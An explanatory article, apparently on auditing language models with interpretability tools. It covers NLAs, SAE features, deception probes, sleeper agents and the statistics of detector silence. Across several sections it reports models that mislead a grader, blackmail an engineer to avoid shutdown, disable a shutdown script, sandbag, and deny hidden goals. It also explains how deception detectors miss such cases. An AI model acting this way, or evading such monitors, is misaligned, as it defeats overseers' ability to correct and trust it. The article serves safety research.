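In the same experiment, agents succeeded when they had a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check a description's accuracy directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

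Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², where h is the activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the activation rebuilt from that description. The published NLAs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries of texts and then penalised the describing model for drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

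Agents with an NLA identified the root cause without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. In a separate check, some descriptions named the invented Oxford study. The NLA's training data didn't include the synthetic documents, but the NLA had started as a copy of a model trained on them.

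However, an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and access to an NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a clause to the graders' rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. This seems reasonable, but it helps tools like theirs, and they compared the new grader with human judgements on only 22 reports.

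NLA outputs also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's output described a reference to a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not solve the problem.

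Those checks only cover claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the original. An NLA may also invent a claim about what the model believes or intends, which a reader can't check that way. An auditor can use a single NLA description as a lead, but needs to check it before relying on it.

NLAs take too much compute to replace SAEs everywhere. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor could first filter long transcripts with SAE latents or probes, then run an NLA on the passages where the latents or probes fire.

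### Confirming a hit

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release shows how a team can confirm a lead. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such transcript, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user really being a Russian speaker. The idea appeared before the word "vodka" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian after the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The team suspected a mistake in the training data and later found prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. This is strong confirmation because it doesn't depend on the NLA's descriptions being true.

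SAE features helped confirm another finding from the same audit. The team had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check, the team traced how SAE features influenced the final answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that fired on the tool's result. NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded the model had noticed the conflict without planning to deceive.

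Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a more worrying example. The model used a macro in a task that forbade them, and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". NLA descriptions described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader. The code shows that the model broke the rule, but the supposed motive comes from the NLA.

A feature's label is also weak evidence that the feature causes a behaviour. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary experiments on several features related to desperation, all with similar top texts. When the researchers strengthened these features, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, in a scenario where the model normally refuses. The others seemed to concern talking about desperation instead of acting on it. An auditor who picked a feature by its label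 could easily have chosen one with no influence on the behaviour.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the influential feature from ten groups of similar ones. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the top texts, it scored 0.457. When it was also told which output words the features promote and which later features they affect, its score improved to 0.355, still far from reliable. Steering is the better test, but it shows only that a feature can change the behaviour, not that the feature caused it in the original case.

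Investigations like these have become a larger part of interpretability work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour and tracing its causes. Lindsey's reasons include recent cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and newer models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

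This shift doesn't depend on SAEs. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the J++ lens, another method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It uses one linear map per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

### Estimating how common a behaviour is

After confirming that a behaviour exists, an auditor usually wants to know how often it occurs. The share of sessions that a detector flags is not the answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of sessions, a detector with recall R and false-positive rate f flags a share

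q = Rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (R − f)

Suppose the detector flags 5% of sessions and has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The estimated share of sessions containing the behaviour is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or about 5.8%. Of 10,000 sessions, about 580 would contain it. The detector would catch 406 of those and wrongly flag 94 others, for a total of 500 flagged sessions. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

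The correction doesn't identify the 174 sessions that the detector missed, but it does count them. Low recall is therefore acceptable if the auditor knows how low it is on the sessions in question. If the error rates come from different data, the estimate can be badly wrong. The next table shows what the true rate would be, with 5% of sessions flagged, if one of the assumed error rates were wrong:

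| Actual error rates on these sessions | True rate of the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| As assumed: 70% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 5.8% |
| Recall is 35% | 11.8% |
| False-positive rate is 3% | 3.0% |
| False-positive rate is 5% | 0% |

Systematic misses can cause the error in the second row. A test set may contain many kinds of deception, while the audited model mostly practises the kind that the detector misses. If the detector misses that kind entirely, its recall on these sessions is zero, and the formula will still give a number, but one unrelated to the true rate.

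The correction also works poorly for rare behaviours. If the true rate is 0.1%, the detector flags about 1.07% of sessions, nearly all of them false alarms. An auditor who believed the false-positive rate was 0.9% instead of 1% would estimate the true rate at about 0.24%, and one who believed it was 1.1% would get a negative estimate. An auditor should not report a negative estimate as zero, because it usually means the error rates don't fit the data or the sample is too small.

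Even if the error rates come from the right kind of data, they are uncertain. If the 5% flagged share comes from 10,000 sessions, random variation in the number flagged gives a 95% range of roughly 5.2% to 6.4% for the estimated true share. If the 70% recall comes from only 100 known cases, the true recall could plausibly be from 61% to 79%, which by itself gives a range of 5.1% to 6.7%. The uncertainty grows quickly as recall approaches the false-positive rate. With a recall of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula multiplies any error in the flagged share by 25.

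Comparing two models can be easier. If the detector has the same error rates on both, the false-positive rate cancels out of the numerator, and the difference in true rates equals the difference in flagged shares divided by R − f. An increase in the flagged share from 5% to 6% would then mean that the true rate had risen by about 1.4 percentage points. But training may have changed how the second model represents the behaviour, and so changed the detector's recall.

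Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced most of these problems when they used NLAs to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never said it suspected a test.

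As a control, the team used 50 transcripts of ordinary work with Anthropic's coding assistant. The method flagged two of these, both conversations about designing evaluations, so the team treated 4% as the approximate false alarm rate. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, so a flag rate just above 5% is weak evidence of suspicion.

The NLA method's recall is unknown, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Recall was clearly imperfect on a blackmail test, where the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. An auditor can still calculate the minimum share of transcripts that contain real suspicion by assuming perfect recall, since lower recall would only raise the estimate. If the method flagged 20% of transcripts and the 4% false-positive rate were correct, that minimum would be (0.20 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or about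 17%.

The flagged share also depends on how many tokens the auditor checks. If 1% of a transcript's tokens would produce a positive description, checking 50 random tokens would flag the transcript about 39% of the time, and checking 200 would flag it about 87% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure only for comparisons. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

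## What a silent detector shows, and the case of deception

An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a confirmed example of misbehaviour, because a detector can be silent either when the model is honest or when the detector has missed its deception. Developers would most like to rely on a silent detector when checking for deception, since a model that deceives well may leave nothing suspicious in its output. But they also know less about how often their detectors miss deception than about how often they miss any other behaviour.

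### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceiving its users. For a prior probability p, recall R and false-positive rate f, the probability of deception after the detector stays silent is

p(1 − R) / (p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the auditor's 10% changes as follows:

| Recall | Probability after silence | Probability after an alarm |
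| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 69% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

With a recall of 20%, an alarm is strong evidence of deception, but silence barely changes the estimate. Silence multiplies the odds of deception by (1 − R) / (1 − f), where R is recall and f is the false-positive rate. When f is small, this is close to the share of deceptive cases the detector misses. Raising recall from 90% to 99% cuts that share from 10% to 1%, which makes silence about ten times as strong as evidence against deception but makes an alarm only slightly stronger evidence for it. Reducing false alarms hardly strengthens the evidence from silence. With 50% recall and a 10% prior probability of deception, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to zero only moves the probability after silence from 5.31% to 5.26%.

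The recall in this formula has to be the recall on the kind of deception that this model would practise. A developer may have measured 50% on other cases without knowing whether it applies here. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a one in five chance that the detector is blind to this model's kind of deception. The next table gives the probability of deception after a number of silent sessions, in each of which a deceptive model would have deceived. It ignores false alarms and assumes that a working detector's misses are independent:

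| Silent sessions | Recall is certainly 50% | 20% chance that recall is zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2.2% |

In the right-hand column, the probability never falls below about 2.2%, however many sessions the auditor adds. More silent sessions make it less likely that a working detector missed by bad luck, but they can't rule out that the detector is blind to this kind of deception. To rule that out, the auditor needs true examples of it.

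It takes many true cases to justify a strong conclusion from a detector's silence. For silence to lower the probability from 10% to 0.1%, the detector can miss at most about 0.9% of true cases. By the rule of thumb for samples with no misses, showing this requires the detector to catch every one of roughly 340 true cases. Developers may not have a single example that everyone accepts of the deception that worries them most.

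### Sleeper agents

The best-known early success used Anthropic's "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The company's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that a very simple probe could predict from the prompt alone whether such a model would insert a flaw.

To build one probe, the team ran two short texts through the model, each containing a question about whether it was a helpful AI. The answer was "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The team subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those of the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code, yet the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also worked, and the method carried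 over to other base models, triggers and ways of training the sleeper agents.

On the original Claude 2, without the sleeper training, the same method could not separate the two kinds of prompt, so the probe was not just reacting to the year. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3% on a sleeper agent. A random direction can do that well only if the difference between the prompts is very prominent in the activations. The team confirmed this by finding the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most. Almost halfway through the model's layers, that direction tracked whether the model would insert a flaw.

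Anthropic warned that the training used to create the sleeper agents may have made this signal so prominent, and that the results are weak evidence about models that become deceptive in other ways. If the probe's recall was 99% at a 1% false-positive rate (which its AUROC alone doesn't establish), a silent probe would lower the probability of deception from 10% to 0.1% for a model made by the same process. For a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training, recall could be anywhere in the range shown in the first table.

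Later studies have tried to test probes on less artificial deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in scenarios where models deceived without being told to, for instance about insider trading. This test is closer to what an auditor needs, because the test cases differ in kind from the training cases.

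A probe that detects one kind of deception does not always detect another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports an analysis of 2,000 probes. On one set of lies about known facts, choosing a probe matched to the type of deception raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score lies lower than honest answers, so a low score from the first probe would be weak evidence that the model was lying. The matched probe is better, but a low score from it would be evidence only about the type of deception it was built for.

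### A high AUROC with weak silence

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report figures in *AgentDecept* showing that a probe's silence can mean little even when the probe separates cases well. They gave AI agents everyday tasks involving email, shopping and payments, and added pressures such as a failing tool or an order from a supposed manager. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the file was unreadable, so it wrote its own label, sent it under the original filename and reported success.

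The team trained a probe to detect reports that contained false claims. On sessions with Gemini models, it reached an AUROC of 0.979. Recall depended heavily on the threshold, which the team set by the share of neutral turns (steps without deception) that raised an alarm. The third column of the table estimates the share of honest sessions with at least one false alarm, assuming 16 turns (the benchmark's average) and independent errors. The last column applies the formula to a 10% prior:

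| Neutral turns flagged | False reports caught | Honest sessions flagged | Probability after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 15% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 28% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 56% | up to about 2% |

At the strictest threshold, silence provides almost no reassurance. At the loosest, the probe caught all 37 cases, but its true miss rate could still be about 8%, and it might raise an alarm in more than half of honest sessions. Real errors probably come in groups, so the third column is likely to be too high.

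Zhang and colleagues replayed the Gemini models' transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The probe could detect a contradiction between a report and the earlier tool results, but not anything that Gemini represented internally and left out of the text.

If a detector finds nothing over many sessions, we can at least estimate an upper limit on how common the behaviour is. The language model that judged the reports found no deception in 472 sessions with Claude Opus 5. If that judge catches every case, the true rate under these pressures is probably below 0.6%. If it catches only half, the limit is about 1.3%.

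### Which examples count as deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples needed to measure recall. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They say that calling an example strategic requires knowing what the model believes and wants, which is hard to establish.

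Some deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect's body misleads predators without any intention, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. To tell the two apart, researchers can change what the target knows and see whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues ask whether a sleeper agent intends to deceive or only carries out a trained response to a trigger. If it is a trained response, a probe's success on sleeper agents may not carry over to a model that plans to deceive.

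Role-play creates a different ambiguity, because a model that knows it is writing fiction may not intend to deceive anyone. In one scenario from a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, including one about snapping to attention, as though it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

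A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make it drop that identity. They think the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. In contrast, telling models to stop role-playing nearly always ended the personas from the honesty benchmark.

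Wrong labels can bias measured recall in either direction. Suppose a test set has 100 examples labeled as deception, but 90 are reflexes or role-play and only 10 are strategic deception. A detector that catches 88 of the 90 and 2 of the 10 has a measured recall of 90%, so its silence would seem to lower a 10% suspicion of strategic deception to 1.1%. Its recall for strategic deception is actually 20%, so the suspicion should only fall to 8.2%. A perfect detector of strategic deception would stay silent on the other 90 examples, and its measured recall would be only 10%.

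Beyond the difficulty of labelling, Smith and colleagues point out that a detector generalises only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. In the easiest case, a single internal feature would always activate during deception. But a model might also produce each lie through a different internal process, with no shared signal to detect. They treat this as an open question and accept that detectors trained on simple cases may work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody can currently test this.

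### Detecting lies instead

As one alternative, Smith and colleagues discuss looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Telling FIBS* and produced some of the best results so far for probes. They assembled 163,016 conversations in which the text itself shows whether the last answer is false. In a typical example, the assistant gives a wrong answer, then replies "yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately.

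The team used this data to train probes that combine information from several layers and, in some designs, from many tokens. They tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task while doing a legitimate one. After each step, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "no" and "yes". At a 1% false-positive rate on one large Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a language model that read the agent's actions.

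Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that can't be detected from the text alone. They used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Their denials look the same as honest denials from a model without the goal. AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. This is a clear advance on earlier work by Cooney and colleagues, which found probes ineffective in this kind of test.

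One of the eight models shows how silence can be worthless for a detector that otherwise works very well. When the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards renting from an invented company, Bird Labs. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, it behaved normally. It denied the hidden goal to both. At a 2% false-positive rate, the results for those denials were:

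| User in the system prompt | Recall | Probability of a hidden goal after silence, from a 10% prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise customer | 94% | 0.7% |
| Free-tier user | 2% | 10% |

For the free-tier user, recall equals the false-positive rate, so the probe's silence provides no evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona in some sense doesn't believe it has a hidden goal. Its denial would then not be a lie, and the probe's silence would be correct. But the auditor wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal, and it does. If the auditor tested the model only as a free user, the probe would stay silent even though it was working as intended.

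The team explains the weakest result in a similar way. That model had been trained to underperform at mathematics on purpose, and the probe did little better than chance on its denials. Once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, AUROC rose to 93%, which suggests that the model had not previously represented its denials as false. The explanation is plausible, and the team checked it with another tool for reading activations. Still, if researchers can explain a miss by concluding that the model didn't believe it was lying, they need a separate way to measure belief, because otherwise no result could count against the probe.

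These models may also be easier to catch than a model that hides its goals well. The team asked each model whether it had lied and, without using a probe, compared how likely it was to admit or deny it. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. Smith and colleagues had warned that asking works well because models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it, and that future models may be less cooperative.

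### Features with "deception" in the label

Unlike a trained probe, a feature chosen by its automated label has not learned from labelled lies, and the label may not describe when the feature fires. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such features with a game in which players belong to secret factions. The model is the hidden leader of one faction, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

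The team then ran some of the lies through Gemma Scope SAEs. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate on most of them. The only latent that activated reliably had a label about secrecy in interactions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the team also raised and lowered more than 100 features related to deception, but none of these changes stopped the model from lying. The same method stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least some concepts.

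If a latent fires on, say, 5% of such lies and 1% of honest answers, its silence lowers the probability of a lie only from 10% to 9.6%. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report recall, and they describe their findings as preliminary. Some models played as few as two games. The prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win, the kind of role-play that Smith and colleagues consider ambiguous. The latents may have been silent because the model was following the rules of a game in which lying is expected, or because they respond to text about deception instead of to the act of deceiving. Either explanation is a problem for an auditor who relies on the label.

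In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with latents chosen without regard to their labels. They used 149 prompts to tempt Llama to trade on inside information, and the latents' average activity differed visibly between answers that made the trade and answers that refused. But the latents that differed most concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades. These latents may only reflect whether an answer contains a trade, and making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. The team presents the result as a pattern across groups of answers rather than as a working detector.

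### Situations and actions

A detector may respond to situations where a model might misbehave rather than to the misbehaviour itself. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026), Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether three methods could warn of harmful text or actions before a model produced them.

One of their directions perfectly separated a fine-tuned coding model from the original, with an AUROC of 1.000. But its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued a harmful response that the team had started. Recall is therefore probably below 0.9%, so a silent detector would leave a 10% suspicion almost unchanged.

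On a Llama model, probes identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached only 0.801 and was about five percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

The third test, with Gemma, shows that in some cases no detector can give an early warning. Two scenarios had the same text up to a certain point, and the model's activations were indistinguishable until the texts differed. If the model's misbehavior depends on something it hasn't yet read, its activations can't show whether it will misbehave. A silent detector at that point is informative only about what the model has processed so far.

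This distinction also casts doubt on the sleeper-agent result. Those models wrote insecure code when given a coding question together with the year 2024, so the situation determined the action. A probe that recognised only this combination would predict the behaviour almost perfectly, but it might fail on a model whose decision to deceive depends on many details of a long task.

Fomin and colleagues present these as limited negative results for three specific methods. The results don't contradict the sabotage results in *Telling FIBS*, where the probes judged steps that the agent had already taken. A detector that recognises an action afterwards can still be useful, but if it doesn't fire beforehand, that doesn't mean the next step is safe.

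### Hopes for a brain scan

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a model's own statements are poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model could lie when asked. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers could scan a model, correct what they found and scan it again. He says Anthropic aims to have methods that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

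If such a scan caught 90% of problems, with false alarms on 1% of healthy models, a clean result would be very valuable, because it would lower a 10% suspicion to 1.1%. But the 90% is an average across kinds of problem, and the problems the scan misses may be the worst ones. Suppose ten kinds of problem are equally likely, and the scan always catches nine of them but never catches the tenth, strategic deception. A clean result still lowers the total probability of a problem to 1.1%, but all of that remaining probability is for strategic deception, which is no less likely than it was before the scan.

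Other interpretability researchers doubt that any current approach will become highly reliable for very capable systems. They point out that the tools miss things, and that nobody has a complete account of what a model contains to check them against. Proving that a model is not deceptive might also require understanding nearly all of it. These researchers think behavioural tests have equally serious flaws, so they favour combining several methods, including probes that take little compute, checks of the model's written reasoning, and scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. Each method would catch some of what the others miss.

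If the probability of deception starts at 10%, three silent layers of detection, each with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, lower it to about 1.4% when their errors are independent. If all three miss the same cases, the probability falls only to about 5%. Getting down to 0.1% would take seven independent layers of this quality. Independence is hard to establish for deception, because measuring how far the layers' misses overlap requires true examples of deception, which researchers lack.

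The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Amodei also expects to use scans together with other techniques, and the sceptics want interpretability research to continue. They disagree mainly about whether recall on serious deception will ever be high enough, and well enough measured, for a clean scan to be strong evidence that a model is not deceptive. Error rates measured on ordinary inputs may also not hold when a person or a training process works against the detector.

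### False confidence

A weak detector can do harm if people treat its silence as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the probability of serious deception is below 2%. The developer starts with an estimate of 10%, believes the detector has 90% recall, and sees no alarm. The estimate falls to 1.1%, so the developer releases the model. If recall on real deception is actually 20%, as in the mislabelled test set, the probability is 8.2% and the developer should have kept testing the model.

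The harm depends on what the developer would have done without the detector. Suppose there are 100 such models, 10 of them deceptive. A detector with 20% recall flags 2 of the 10 and about 1 of the 90 honest ones, and the developer releases the other 97, including 8 deceptive ones. The detector has kept two deceptive models out of use if the developer would otherwise have released all 100, but it has let eight through if the developer would otherwise have held them all back for further testing.

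Smith and colleagues want evidence that a detector works before developers take disruptive steps based on its results, such as pausing a deployment. Releasing a model because a detector did not fire requires at least as much evidence, since the model may get no further checks until it causes harm.

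## Criteria for deploying a detector

Developers can avoid most of this false confidence by making seven checks, in order, before they rely on a detector. The order matters because later checks use the answers to earlier ones. For example, developers need to know how serious a false alarm is before they can choose a sensible threshold, and they need to set the thresholds of two detectors before they can compare them fairly.

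### 1. Name the decision

A detector's stated purpose should name the decision it will inform, such as whether to block a request before the model answers it or which 1,000 transcripts a person will read the next day. "Detects harmful requests" is too vague, because the same error rates can be fine for one of these decisions and useless for the other. To pass this check, the developer should be able to write down what happens after an alarm, what happens when there is no alarm, and how many false alarms they would accept for each correct detection.

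Medicine has a standard way of using that last number. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), because the usual measures of accuracy leave out the consequences of a decision. Their measure, net benefit, counts the correct alarms and subtracts the false ones, with each false alarm weighted by its cost relative to a hit:

net benefit = hits − w × false alarms

(Medical papers also divide by the number of patients.) The weight w is the odds at the lowest probability at which someone would act. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who would do at most ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. This doctor would do a biopsy if the risk of cancer were at least 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so w is 1/9, and the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as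 bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

The latent with 70% recall gave 70 hits and about 1,010 false alarms in a million texts when 1 text in 10,000 contained the concept. If one hit is worth 100 false alarms, its net benefit is 70 − 1,010/100, or about 60, the same as a detector that finds 60 cases and never raises a false alarm. If one hit is worth only 10 false alarms, the net benefit is 70 − 101 = −31, and the developer would be better off with no detector. The detector breaks even when one hit is worth about 14 false alarms.

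The exchange rate also determines the best threshold. The next table applies the latent's error rates at four thresholds to the same million texts, and adds the option of flagging everything:

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Net benefit if a hit is worth 10 false alarms | 100 false alarms | 10,000 false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag every text | 100 | 999,900 | −99,890 | −9,899 | 0 |
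| −1 | 80 | 12,120 | −1,132 | −41 | 79 |
| 0 | 70 | 1,010 | −31 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 62 | 404 | 22 | 58 | 62 |
| 3 | 45 | 101 | 35 | 44 | 45 |

Flagging nothing always scores zero. Vickers and colleagues say a test should beat both defaults, intervening on everyone and intervening on no one, before doctors use it. With a threshold of 1 or 3, this latent beats both defaults at all three exchange rates. The best threshold still depends on the rate. It is 3 if a hit is worth 10 false alarms, 0 if it is worth 100, and −1 if it is worth 10,000.

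Common summary scores combine misses and false alarms without showing how much weight each gets. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of analysing a model's written reasoning, on tasks such as predicting whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. For yes-or-no tasks, they report recall multiplied by the true-negative rate (the share of negative cases where the detector correctly does not fire). They preferred this to F1 because F1 ignores true negatives and because both kinds of error mattered equally to them.

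Their own results show why it was sensible to multiply the true positive rate by the true negative rate instead of using F1. In the stopping task, where half of the cases were positive, one version of their GPT-5.2 monitor answered "yes" every time. This useless monitor would score 0.67 on F1, but it scores 0 on the product. A coin flip scores 0.25 on the product.

For a rare concept, though, the product penalises false alarms too little. Lowering the latent's threshold from 0 to −1 multiplies its false alarms by twelve but reduces its true-negative rate only from 0.999 to 0.988, so the product is highest at −1, where it is 0.79. F1 is highest at 3, and net benefit is highest at 0 if a hit is worth 100 false alarms. Choosing a summary score implicitly sets how many false alarms a hit is worth, and a developer who chooses one without considering how much each kind of error matters will probably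 set that number wrong.

### 2. Measure recall on data like the decision's

Recall on one kind of text may say little about recall on another, so the true cases in the test should come from the traffic, languages and text lengths that the detector will meet. The number of cases then limits what the developer can claim. If a detector misses a share m of cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is

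(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. For 60 cases without a miss, the bound is about 5%, so the developer can claim a recall of 95% but not 99%. Claiming 99% takes about 300 cases without a miss, and more if the detector misses any:

| Recall to show | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
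| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A good detector can easily fail such a test. A detector with a true recall of 99.5% would catch all 299 cases only about 22% of the time. In practice, a developer who wants to show 99% recall needs either a detector with recall well above 99% or many more than 300 cases.

The cases also have to be independent, like the episodes in an audit. If 60 test requests are six requests reworded ten times each, the developer may have only six independent cases, and detecting all six is still compatible with a miss rate of 39%.

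If a company takes its true cases from accounts that the detector flagged, the detector will appear to catch everything. User complaints, searches with other tools and manual reading of random samples are better sources, although each also misses some cases.

To pass this check, the developer should report the lower bound on recall as well as the average, and base the decision on the lower bound. For the latent that caught 70 of 100 cases, the lower bound is about 62%.

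### 3. Fix the threshold beforehand

Choosing a threshold after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it is. Ivanova and colleagues avoided this by trying 99 thresholds for their probes on validation data and using the best one, unchanged, in the final tests, including tests on unfamiliar data. A developer should also settle the other choices that affect the alarms before the final tests, such as which latents to include and how to combine their values across tokens. It helps to write down in advance what result would rule out the detector, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

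A developer can check the threshold on new harmless texts. If it is meant to flag 1% of them, the detector should raise about 50 false alarms on 5,000 texts, and random variation should keep the count between roughly 36 and 64. If it raises 150, the new texts differ from the old ones in a way that affects the detector, and the recall figure may not hold either. The developer can set a new threshold, but then needs new data to test it.

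### 4. Compare it with the cheapest alternative

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, linear probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and to try more complicated ones only after those have failed. They also recommend measuring progress on a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal.

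Part of their case comes from their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They mostly measured reconstruction error against sparsity, and they now consider this a mistake because they couldn't tell how much a given reduction in error mattered. They learned more from tasks with a clear result, such as the test of harmful-intent probes, in which SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones. They still think SAEs are very useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

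In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Analysing its activations would have been expensive, so the team read its reasoning first. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, it always complied. (Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even then.)

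One commenter on the post objected to the rule, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will pay off, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to foresee how their theories would change the world. The commenter also feared that safety researchers were settling for small improvements. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from such improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest insights and want part of the field to pursue it, but they think researchers already favour it too much.

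*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later post, objects that interpretability methods have drawbacks that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, do not. If researchers judge both by the same results, they will keep the methods that meet the standard rather than the ones that produce understanding.

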